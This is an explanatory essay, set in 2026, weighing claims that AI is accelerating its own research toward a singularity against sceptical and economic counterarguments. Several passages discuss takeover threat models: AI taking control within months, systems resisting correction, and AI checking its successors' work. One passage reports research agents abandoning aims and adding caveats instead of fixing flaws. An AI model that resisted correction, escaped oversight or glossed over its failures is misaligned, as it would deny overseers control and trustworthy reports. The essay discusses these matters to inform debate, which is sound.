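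The rise in the success rate from 23 to 46 per cent is strong evidence that AI can do more of the research than it could in the spring, but it does not show that progress doubled. A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it cannot keep doubling even if capability does. The rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers learned over the summer what agents were good at, the rate would have risen without any improvement in the models, whereas if they gave them harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement.

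Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. This count of effort has similar limits, because a workday of agent effort may produce a discovery or a failed attempt that somebody has to clean up.

These figures seem hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. Researchers can finish their work in a tenth of the time only if the parts that AI cannot speed up took no more than a tenth of their time to begin with. Agents that fail at half of the jobs lasting a few hours seem to leave people more work than that. The comparison is rough, since Cotra's estimate concerns Anthropic and an agent's failed attempt may still save a person time, but it is a reason to place "ten times" in the upper part of a wide range.

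*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same OpenAI data. It compares the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time inside the company with the length extrapolated from benchmark results, which was 33 times as long. For Google's internal data, the extrapolated length was 41 times as long. Benchmarks consist of clean tasks with clear answers, and METR's estimate depends on such tasks too.

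### A single jump or a continuing acceleration

If METR is right, Anthropic's progress has departed from the steady exponential path it was on before October 2025. In the model, either the pace k rose once, as researchers adopted capable agents, with p still equal to 1, or p is greater than 1 and the pace will keep rising. METR compared one earlier period with one later period, and the two rates fit both explanations equally well.

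The accounts diverge quickly from here. If capability used to double every 12 months and now doubles every 6 because of a single jump in pace, it will rise fourfold over the next year and sixteenfold over two. If instead p = 2 and the next doubling takes 6 months, the later ones take 3 months, then six weeks, and so on, and capability becomes infinite in the equation after a year. Several more measurements at regular intervals would show whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. Researchers would also need to separate the effect of AI from that of larger chip budgets, because in an equation where capability drives all growth, the growth caused by extra spending looks like feedback.

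Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the data already rule out the mildest interpretation, which is that Anthropic made one unusually large advance with Claude Mythos, a powerful model it announced in April, and then continued at the old rate. The released models alone are consistent with that interpretation, but scores from unreleased models continue to climb along a steeper line, which makes it hard to sustain. He is right that a steeper line reflects more than one unusually good model, but a single change of pace would be enough to produce a line with a constant slope.

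An earlier acceleration in recent years had a different cause. METR also measures how long a task, in human working time, models can complete with a 50% success rate. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, that length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and later about tenfold a year. The growth rate roughly doubled, since two years of threefold growth give a ninefold increase. The post attributes the change largely to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies were rapidly increasing the share of computing power they devoted to it, and the post predicted that growth would slow once that share was large.

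Tom Davidson, who builds models of how AI might automate research, breaks the feedback into steps in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, along with computing power for experiments. More effort then yields more capable AI. He thinks METR's result greatly strengthens the first link, because a moderate rise in capability produced a large rise in labour.

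The second link is the main point of dispute. Some economists have argued that chips limit research so tightly that extra labour would hardly matter. Davidson says that a doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing power rules out the strong form of this view. But the limit could still take effect later, when agents generate ideas far faster than the company can test them. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, so progress would have to wait for larger training runs. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

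Davidson concluded that AI will probably automate AI research much sooner than he had believed. He treated it as a separate question whether progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. He found only moderate evidence that it will, and wrote that it "still could go either way". Other writers did not separate the two questions. Linch wrote that the world was already in the early to middle stages of "autonomous runaway AI research acceleration" and expected the speed-up to go from twofold to fourfold to eightfold. METR's report does not support the word "autonomous", because it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

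By the usual definition, recursive self-improvement with little human guidance has not begun, but the acceleration that might lead to it probably has. Of Eden's three claims, only acceleration has direct evidence so far.

Even if p = 1, there is still some reason for urgency. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of predicting when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extrapolating the recent pace, with no further acceleration, gave a date by the end of 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation can speed up progress further, gave early 2027 in one version. All the methods assume that recent trends continue, and one relies on the employees' self-reports, which Lifland and colleagues warn may be too optimistic. But the results show that a single, permanent doubling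 of pace would be enough for very powerful systems to arrive soon.

### People who welcome it and people who want to stop it

Altman and Musk accept the feedback argument and mostly welcome what they think is coming. Axios reported that Altman told the Relentless podcast, "I've been waiting for this my whole life." In *The Gentle Singularity* he proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, by making AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Investors have also put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a startup founded to build self-improving AI, according to Axios.

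Others accept the same argument and conclude that companies should stop. Lifland and colleagues say developers are not on track to align an AI researcher that outperforms people, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems might take control within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

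The model helps explain their alarm. On the accelerating path, researchers have 12 months to study one generation of systems, 6 months for the next and 3 for the one after that. Each generation is more capable and leaves less time to find its faults. If AI systems do the research, they may also be the ones checking the work. People who welcome the singularity usually reply that the same systems can speed up safety research too. That may be true, but capability research has clear scores to aim at, and it is much harder to measure whether a system will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

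Organised demands for a halt predate this evidence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Musk, who founded xAI the same year, but no major laboratory paused.

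Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in Time magazine that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by tracking the sale of advanced chips and, as a last resort, by destroying data centres that broke the agreement. He and Nate Soares set out the reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and they cannot tell what aims this process has produced. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would almost certainly want something different from what people want, and that people would lose the conflict.

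This argument depends on the step from imperfect training to extinction. Critics accept that developers cannot fully inspect a model's goals, but they doubt that small errors must lead to catastrophe, since companies can test and correct models as they go. Yudkowsky replies that the correction has to work before a system can resist it, and that there would be no second attempt.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

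PauseAI, an activist group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international treaty to halt work on the most powerful general systems until developers can make them safe. A passage on its website, written when Anthropic's newest model was Claude 3, quoted an estimate of a 15 per cent chance of AGI in 2024 and urged people to act on "the small chance that we could be months away". The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is now one of Lifland's co-authors. AGI did not arrive in 2024, which is consistent with a 15 per cent forecast, and someone who thinks the harm would be extreme can reasonably want precautions at such odds. But an argument of this form can justify a pause in any year, so it gives little guidance about when to end one.

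Stop AI, a smaller group based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. It describes itself as non-violent and uses civil disobedience. Police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

The usual objection to all these proposals is Vinge's point about competition. The companies make it too, since one that pauses alone falls behind rivals it may consider more reckless. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's findings with calls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the growth of capabilities. Supporters of a pause reply that competition is why they want a treaty. They argue that governments could verify compliance because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Verification will become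 harder if better methods let developers train such models with fewer chips, and that kind of progress has accelerated.

A pause would also change the model. The equation treats k as a constant, but k depends on investment and law, which governments can alter. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises forecasts that leave out such reactions, including a model of self-improvement that explicitly assumes no outside disruption. He distinguishes a technological singularity from a "social singularity", a break in society caused by people expecting the technological one. Investors who fund self-improving AI and protesters who block a company's doors are both responding to that expectation, but they push the pace of AI development in opposite directions.

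### Why "Luddite" fits this movement badly

The insult implies ignorance, but Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks that underlie today's models, and Christiano and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI. They could still be wrong, and other experts reject their predictions.

Yudkowsky's history fits the insult even less well. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first hoped to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. He later decided that nobody knew how to make it safe, and the organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He opposes building superintelligence now because he expects it to be very powerful.

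People who use "Luddite" as an insult often have in mind the Luddite fallacy, the belief that labour-saving machines cause lasting unemployment across the whole economy. Friedberg was talking about jobs when he mentioned "a Luddite idea". Yudkowsky's argument would stand even if AI created more jobs than it destroyed. The two concerns overlap somewhat, since the 2025 statement lists "human economic obsolescence" alongside the loss of freedom and human extinction.

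Their demands are also narrower than the word suggests. The 2023 letter said it did not seek a pause on AI development in general, and the 2025 statement began by saying AI tools might bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Even Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology, though he would drop the exemption if it complicated a ban.

The historical Luddites are an imperfect comparison for the pause movement. They attacked machines that were already in workshops, and they could see how employers were using them. The pause movement is mainly trying to prevent systems that do not exist yet, based on predictions about what those systems would do. Those predictions could be wrong, whereas some Nottinghamshire knitters had already seen their pay fall.

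## The case that singularity talk misdescribes AI progress

A person can accept that AI has sped up AI research and still think "singularity" is the wrong word for what is happening. Critics object that people who use the word leave it undefined, that they profit from what they say, that institutions absorb inventions slowly, and that growth curves flatten. Each objection could be right while the others are wrong, and the results of late 2026 have weakened some much more than others.

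### Ten tasks in place of a definition

Marcus wrote in August 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody except him had asked the chief executives what they meant by "singularity". He therefore measured AI against ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if AI could do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Brundage would give $20,000 if it could not. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is more than about 91 per cent.

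Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do: follow the plot of a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write a newspaper-quality obituary without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert: write a persuasive legal brief with no made-up cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The other four would challenge the best people alive. AI would have to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre discovery, each with little or no human involvement, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

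In August Marcus counted at most two tasks that AI could do. AI can now do the one about proofs. The November proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and Valiant's conjecture don't meet the strict version of that test, which asks AI to formalize twenty published papers from different fields without a failure, because they were new arguments. But the companies released them directly in Lean, and formalizing an ordinary paper should take less work than formalizing the Riemann proof.

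The discovery task is harder to judge. The Riemann proof is surely of the required calibre, but Alpöge guided the work, which a strict judge could call more than a little human involvement. The coding task has to be done "reliably", and OpenAI's agents still fail most jobs that involve writing code to serve a model. A single invented fact would also make an obituary or a legal brief fail the task, however good the rest was.

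AI has therefore succeeded first in the group that the two men considered hardest. This fits Marcus's view that intelligence has many dimensions and that progress on some is weak evidence of progress on others. He doubts that later generations will identify one moment as the singularity, and he called Hassabis's "foothills" claim safer than Altman's.

Supporters of the word "singularity" rely on the fact that a process can be under way before anyone agrees on what to call it. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, suggested that the beginning might look like six days in November. Besides the mathematical proofs, he mentioned a historian who used GPT-6 Astra to name the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. Such a list is good evidence of acceleration, but it cannot show a break in history, because steady exponential progress would also produce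 weeks with more results than any before them.

Supporters have a stronger answer on control. Marcus says that people can still shut these systems off, and that companies carry on mostly out of greed. But if every company carries on because its rivals do, nobody controls the pace, even though every machine can be shut off. Vinge described this competition in 1993, and Marcus partly concedes the point when he cites greed.

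### Invention is not diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer the most developed alternative to singularity talk in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By calling AI "normal", they mean that it will change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades, with people and institutions in control of how it happens.

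They divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption is the decision to use the product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require new skills, new ways of organising work and new laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades.

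In September 2025 the two men published a guide to their views in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology after the essay. They complained that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may be slow to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11 to 12 per cent in a year.

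The ChatGPT figure also supports the other side. GPT-5, released in August 2025, automatically chose when to use a thinking model, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this dramatically raised use of these models. One product change removed a barrier that had lasted almost a year. Other barriers are much harder to remove this way. Their example is American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

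Some later evidence supports them. AI Forecast Ledger's AI news digest, *The Wire* (2026), relays an Ars Technica report of a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people had to review all the code. Marcus points to what he calls the Klarna effect, in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and later quietly hire people again.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI progress feels so fast. People who came to the internet in the 1990s usually tried it at work or at a friend's house before they could afford a computer, so they learned gradually. Now a new AI ability reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor say people usually decide not to.

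In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the arguments about both slow diffusion and speed limits. The two sides are partly talking about different places. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense would begin inside a few companies whose engineers adopt new tools within days and need no regulator's permission. Slow adoption in hospitals and courts would delay when most people noticed the explosion, but not the explosion itself.

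Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that AI cannot remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design, but they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement. In his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind. He did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how close AI is to doing AI research alone.

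*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology in August, describes a test by Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators. They asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave the questions to leading AI agents with thousands of dollars of computing and six days to work. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had suggested directions that impressed the researchers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget unspent. When an automatic reviewer pointed out weaknesses, they added caveats instead of changing their approach.

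Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers admit these problems, and also that they are known for taking one side.

They also argue that remaining bottlenecks would limit any speed-up, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job goes only about twice as fast. If it speeds up 95 per cent of the work by the same amount, the whole job goes about 17 times as fast. The law therefore gives little support to either side until someone measures how much of the work AI would not speed up.

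In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. AI still cannot do the research without people, but METR's findings at Anthropic mean that this is no longer a fair description. Their distinction between tasks with a clear test and open-ended ones has held up better, since METR's estimate and the Riemann proof both concern tasks with a clear test.

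The word "normal" has been disputed nearly as much as "singularity". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI, and asks what is normal about that. Watters (2026) attacked the label from the other direction in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, from a series of talks critical of AI in education, and treated it as a rhetorical move. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to contrast with the idea of superintelligence, so their choice was partly rhetorical.

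### Curves that bend and dates that pass

Many things that grow exponentially at first later level off, as a population does when it runs short of food. The result is an S-curve. The simplest version adds a limit, L, to ordinary exponential growth:

dC/dt = k·C·(1 − C/L)

When C is 1 per cent of L, it grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate, so the two curves look the same. At half of L, it grows at half the exponential rate, and near L it almost stops growing. No one can tell from the early data alone where the limit is, or whether there is one.

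The forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, has argued for years that Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports the exchange. Modis holds that everything subject to competition eventually meets a limit. Kurzweil agrees that each technology flattens, but says that a new one takes over each time, so the whole series keeps rising exponentially. Kurzweil thinks they disagree only about when growth will level off.

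Modis's own record shows how hard it is to locate limits. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. He had called the forecast notional, but his method put the ceiling twenty points too low even though internet use cannot exceed 100 per cent. It therefore deserves little trust as a way to find the ceiling on intelligence, which has no obvious maximum.

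Economists have better evidence that progress gets harder. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study which estimated that research productivity halves about every thirteen years across the American economy, so researchers must double their effort in that time to keep up the same pace. That is hard if only people do the research, but much easier if AI agents can multiply the effort within a year or two. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, takes a position in between, arguing that AI does help to improve AI but that there is too much friction in the process for a sudden take-off.

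The Australian economist John Quiggin is concerned more with the unevenness of technological progress than with its limits. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil in October. He had waited six weeks for the book to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship, although he could download many other books in minutes. Computing had advanced rapidly while transport had barely improved.

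Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, treated this as a question about demand. If the price of computation halves and people buy exactly twice as much, their spending stays the same. This pattern has kept information technology's share of the economy roughly constant for decades. One possibility is that superintelligent agents break the pattern and take over the economy. Another is that AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other fields much as they were. Writing nine days after the Riemann proof was announced, Quiggin found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but said that "no one can tell for sure".

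Some sceptics have claimed limits on AI that it has already passed. Rehak (2025) wrote in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that language models can only produce variations on a statistical average of the texts they were trained on. No text that Claude was trained on contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed, so Rehak was wrong. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted by Fisher and Severini, made a more careful version of the claim. He argued that AI would not outperform people where there is no good information about the desired outcome, because there it can only learn from what people do. The November results don't contradict his argument, because a proof has a definite outcome.

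Forecasts of a singularity have failed for more than a century. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had extrapolated from the growth of coal production, predicted that the pace of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Musk has missed more often than either, with shorter-range forecasts. In 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus challenged his forecast of AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) reports that he then moved the date to 2026, and that he promised self-driving Teslas by the year's end every year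 from 2019 to 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions and had settled five by mid-August. The prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four that failed were Hinton's about radiologists, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

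Five predictions are too few to give a success rate, and the list favours well-publicised ones, which are probably bolder than most. It also groups near misses with predictions that were far off. OpenAI's researchers were using agents heavily by August 2026, so Altman's forecast came true there about a year late. Hinton's forecast about radiologists had a target year of 2021, and the profession still exists.

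Missed dates show that the forecasters were overconfident, so it is reasonable to discount the next date from the same person. They do not show that the event will never happen, and in mathematics forecasters recently erred in the other direction, expecting the Riemann proof to take years longer than it did. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Their forecasts deserve the same caution as Musk's, but counting only the forecasts that were too early leaves out the cases where progress came sooner than expected.

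### Money and prophecy

Marcus says that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job, and Musk is the clearest example. Tesla delivered 9 per cent fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024, and its revenue fell for the first time, yet investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, far more than any other carmaker. Electrek argues that this valuation depends entirely on the belief that Tesla is really an AI and robotics company. Rehak suggests more generally that business motives may be one reason people keep discussing AGI.

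AI development is also expensive. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, and argues that price wars leave little room for profit. This is a strong point about the companies' finances but reveals little about the technology, because an industry can lose money for years on something that works. Marcus also published the essay a week before the Riemann proof, so it could not take that result into account.

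A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, not to think it false. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten reported repeatedly adjusting forecasts based on guesses about the forecasters' motives, and finding this easy to justify but misleading. A speaker's track record is a better guide, and Musk's is bad enough to justify doubting his claims whatever his motives. Almost everyone in the debate can also be accused of having a motive. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called people who warn about AI naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists, while *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true.

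Other critics hear prophecy as well as salesmanship in singularity talk. Kurzweil traces his law of accelerating progress back to the Big Bang, calls the singularity humanity's "destiny", and expects intelligence to spread until it saturates the universe. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) finds something similar in recent books about AGI, which treat AGI less as a technology than as what Andreessen called "our Philosopher's Stone", a substance that will rid human institutions of their faults.

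A claim can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Believers can defend a prophecy against any evidence, and Altman's gradual singularity is almost as hard to refute. But a few more measurements could refute the claim that capabilities now double in half the time. The charge of prophecy therefore fits only some of the people who talk about a singularity, which is easy to miss because they all use the same word.

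### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think this argument is mostly about how technology and history work, rather than about AI itself. They think people's views on those questions shape how they interpret AI systems. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who doubt it, and split each camp by how certain its members are. Their examples include the philosophers Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of superintelligent machines widely known, and Margaret Boden.

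| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | It is likely, but could fail to happen (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead (Boden) | Forecasts are possible, but Kurzweil uses the wrong curve (Modis) |

On this view, anyone who takes a side must answer three questions that science cannot settle: whether a machine can be intelligent and people can recognise it, how long a stretch of history should guide predictions, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that slow them. The result is stagnation if bottlenecks grow faster, steady growth if the two keep pace, and a singularity if innovations grow faster.

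They also doubt that expert surveys avoid this problem. Bostrom relied on such surveys to conclude that human-level machines were likely by mid-century. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and only 31 per cent of the people approached in the more recent survey replied. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer.

Their account fitted the situation better when they wrote it in January 2025 than it does now. Whether machines can really be intelligent matters less once a machine has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof is equally valid either way. The race between innovations and bottlenecks can now be partly measured, and METR's figures changed the minds of professional forecasters, which would not have happened if they had differed only in outlook. But those figures cannot yet show whether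 the acceleration will continue, so for now what people expect will depend on their views of history.

Dividing the debate into two camps also leaves out the position that may have the best evidence behind it. Narayanan says he is not an AI sceptic and expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, which puts him with the transformationalists, but he rejects nearly everything else they believe.

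Fisher and Severini end by warning that people who think AGI is inevitable have every reason to race for it, and that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is plausible, and it makes claims of inevitability partly self-fulfilling. But they do not try to measure how much of the race comes from that belief rather than from the pursuit of profit or from results that would have impressed investors anyway.

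## The case that resistance to AI repeats the Luddites' mistake

Friedberg's phrase "a Luddite idea" compares people who worry about AI with textile workers who blamed machines for their poverty, although the machines later made nearly everybody richer. The comparison fails if the Luddites were right about what machines would do to them, or if AI differs from a loom in an important way. It is still worth considering, because the economic argument behind it is much stronger than the insult suggests.

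### How a workers' name became an insult

The machine-breakers used Ludd's name with pride. Kevin Binfield told NPR that "Luddite" was either their own word for themselves or a term of praise among them, and that the authorities then took it over. The workers were still using Ludd's name in 1812, when the Nottingham Review printed a declaration that framework knitters had signed "by order of King Ludd". Adam Cooper, a linguist quoted in Northeastern's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, describes the later change as a common one, in which a label that people give their own group becomes a label for outsiders and picks up negative connotations.

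Merchant dates the hostile meaning of "Luddite" to the trials. Prosecutors presented the accused as misguided, backward-looking vandals, and he thinks business interests soon found the word useful against anyone who got in their way. He is a partisan, but prosecutors had an obvious reason to make the defendants look ignorant.

By the middle of the twentieth century, people who had never touched a machine could be called Luddites. In a 1959 lecture at Cambridge on the gulf between scientists and literary people, the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow said that intellectuals, and literary ones in particular, "are natural Luddites" (University of Bath, *Intellectuals as natural luddites*, 2019). He complained that writers had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, and he dismissed the responses of Ruskin, William Morris and Thoreau as little more than "screams of horror". But the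 original Luddites were workers afraid for their pay, whereas Snow applied the name to comfortable people who found factories ugly.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that called Musk and Hawking luddites, ran an annual Luddite Award. After a month-long public vote, ITIF (2016) gave the 2015 award to the scientists and public figures who had warned about AI, including Musk. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a hostile reply in ACM Ubiquity, pointed out that the previous year's main winner was the group of American states that barred Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

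The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used "Luddites" broadly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that markets and technology have raised living standards for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, reported that Andreessen's firm made the same case in May 2026 against fears of an AI job apocalypse. The sociologist Steven Vallas told Northeastern that "Luddism" has become a cudgel, and that people who use it this way read the movement's history selectively.

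### How a machine can add jobs to the trade it mechanises

Andreessen and Friedberg are accusing their opponents of the Luddite fallacy, the idea that machines cause lasting unemployment. When a machine lets one weaver do the work of two, cloth gets cheaper, so people buy more of it, and somebody has to make the extra cloth. People who expect the second weaver to have nothing to do are overlooking this extra demand.

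Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, worked out when the extra sales are enough to save the jobs. James Bessen, who studies technology and work at Boston University, starts from the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If a 1 per cent price cut makes people buy 2 per cent more, e is 2. He assumes that competition pushes the price of cloth down to its labour cost, so that when output per worker doubles, the price halves. The number of workers needed is the quantity sold divided by output per worker. If e stays the same throughout, doubling output per worker multiplies employment by

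2ᵉ⁻¹

Suppose that 100 weavers make 10 yards each, or 1,000 yards in all, and a new loom then lets each of them make 20.

| Elasticity (e) | Yards sold after the price halves | Weavers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 | doubles |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | about 1,414 | about 71 | falls by about 29% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | halves |

The same loom can double the workforce or halve it, depending on how much more cloth people buy when it gets cheaper. Bessen points out that if e, the price elasticity of demand, is above 1, faster technical progress creates jobs faster. Pessimists therefore need to show more than that AI is improving quickly.

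In the nineteenth-century American cotton industry, power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour in a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew, according to Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold over the century and consumption rose 100-fold, which implies a little over three times as many workers. Bessen wrote in Slate (2013) that textile jobs quadrupled. Some of that growth came from a larger and richer population as well as from lower prices.

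Then the effect reversed. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. By the formula, doubling output per worker would have more than doubled employment in 1810 but nearly halved it in 1995. He also found declines in steel, from 3.49 to 0.16, and in cars, from 6.77 to 0.15. American mills that wove broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that loss.

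His explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, buy a second set if cloth becomes cheaper, and hang cloth curtains only when it is cheaper still. When the price is high, a cut makes many new uses worth paying for. Once most people have all the clothes and curtains they want, further price cuts hardly increase sales.

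His curves fit the three industries closely over more than a century. But he fitted them after the fact, to industries that had grown enormously, and he warns that nothing guarantees similar demand in the markets where companies use AI. Nobody knows the elasticity of demand for legal advice or software well enough to use it in the formula.

His best-known modern example is also weaker than its reputation. Cash machines cut the number of tellers needed to run an average urban bank branch in the United States from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, and banks responded by opening 43 per cent more urban branches. Tellers did not disappear, and they spent more of their time on customers whose needs a machine could not meet. On these figures, though, urban branches needed about 7 per cent fewer tellers in total in 2004 than in 1988, because the new branches did not fully offset the 35 per cent cut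 in tellers per branch.

### From one industry to the whole economy

The fallacy concerns total unemployment, so an economist refuting it also has to explain what happens to the weavers in the bottom rows of the table. Suppose each weaver earned £10 a week, so that cloth cost £1 a yard and customers spent £1,000. With e at 0.5, customers now buy about 1,414 yards at 50p and spend £707. They have £293 left over, about what the 29 weavers who lost their jobs used to earn. If customers spend it on furniture or haircuts that require as much labour per pound, those trades will need about 29 more people.

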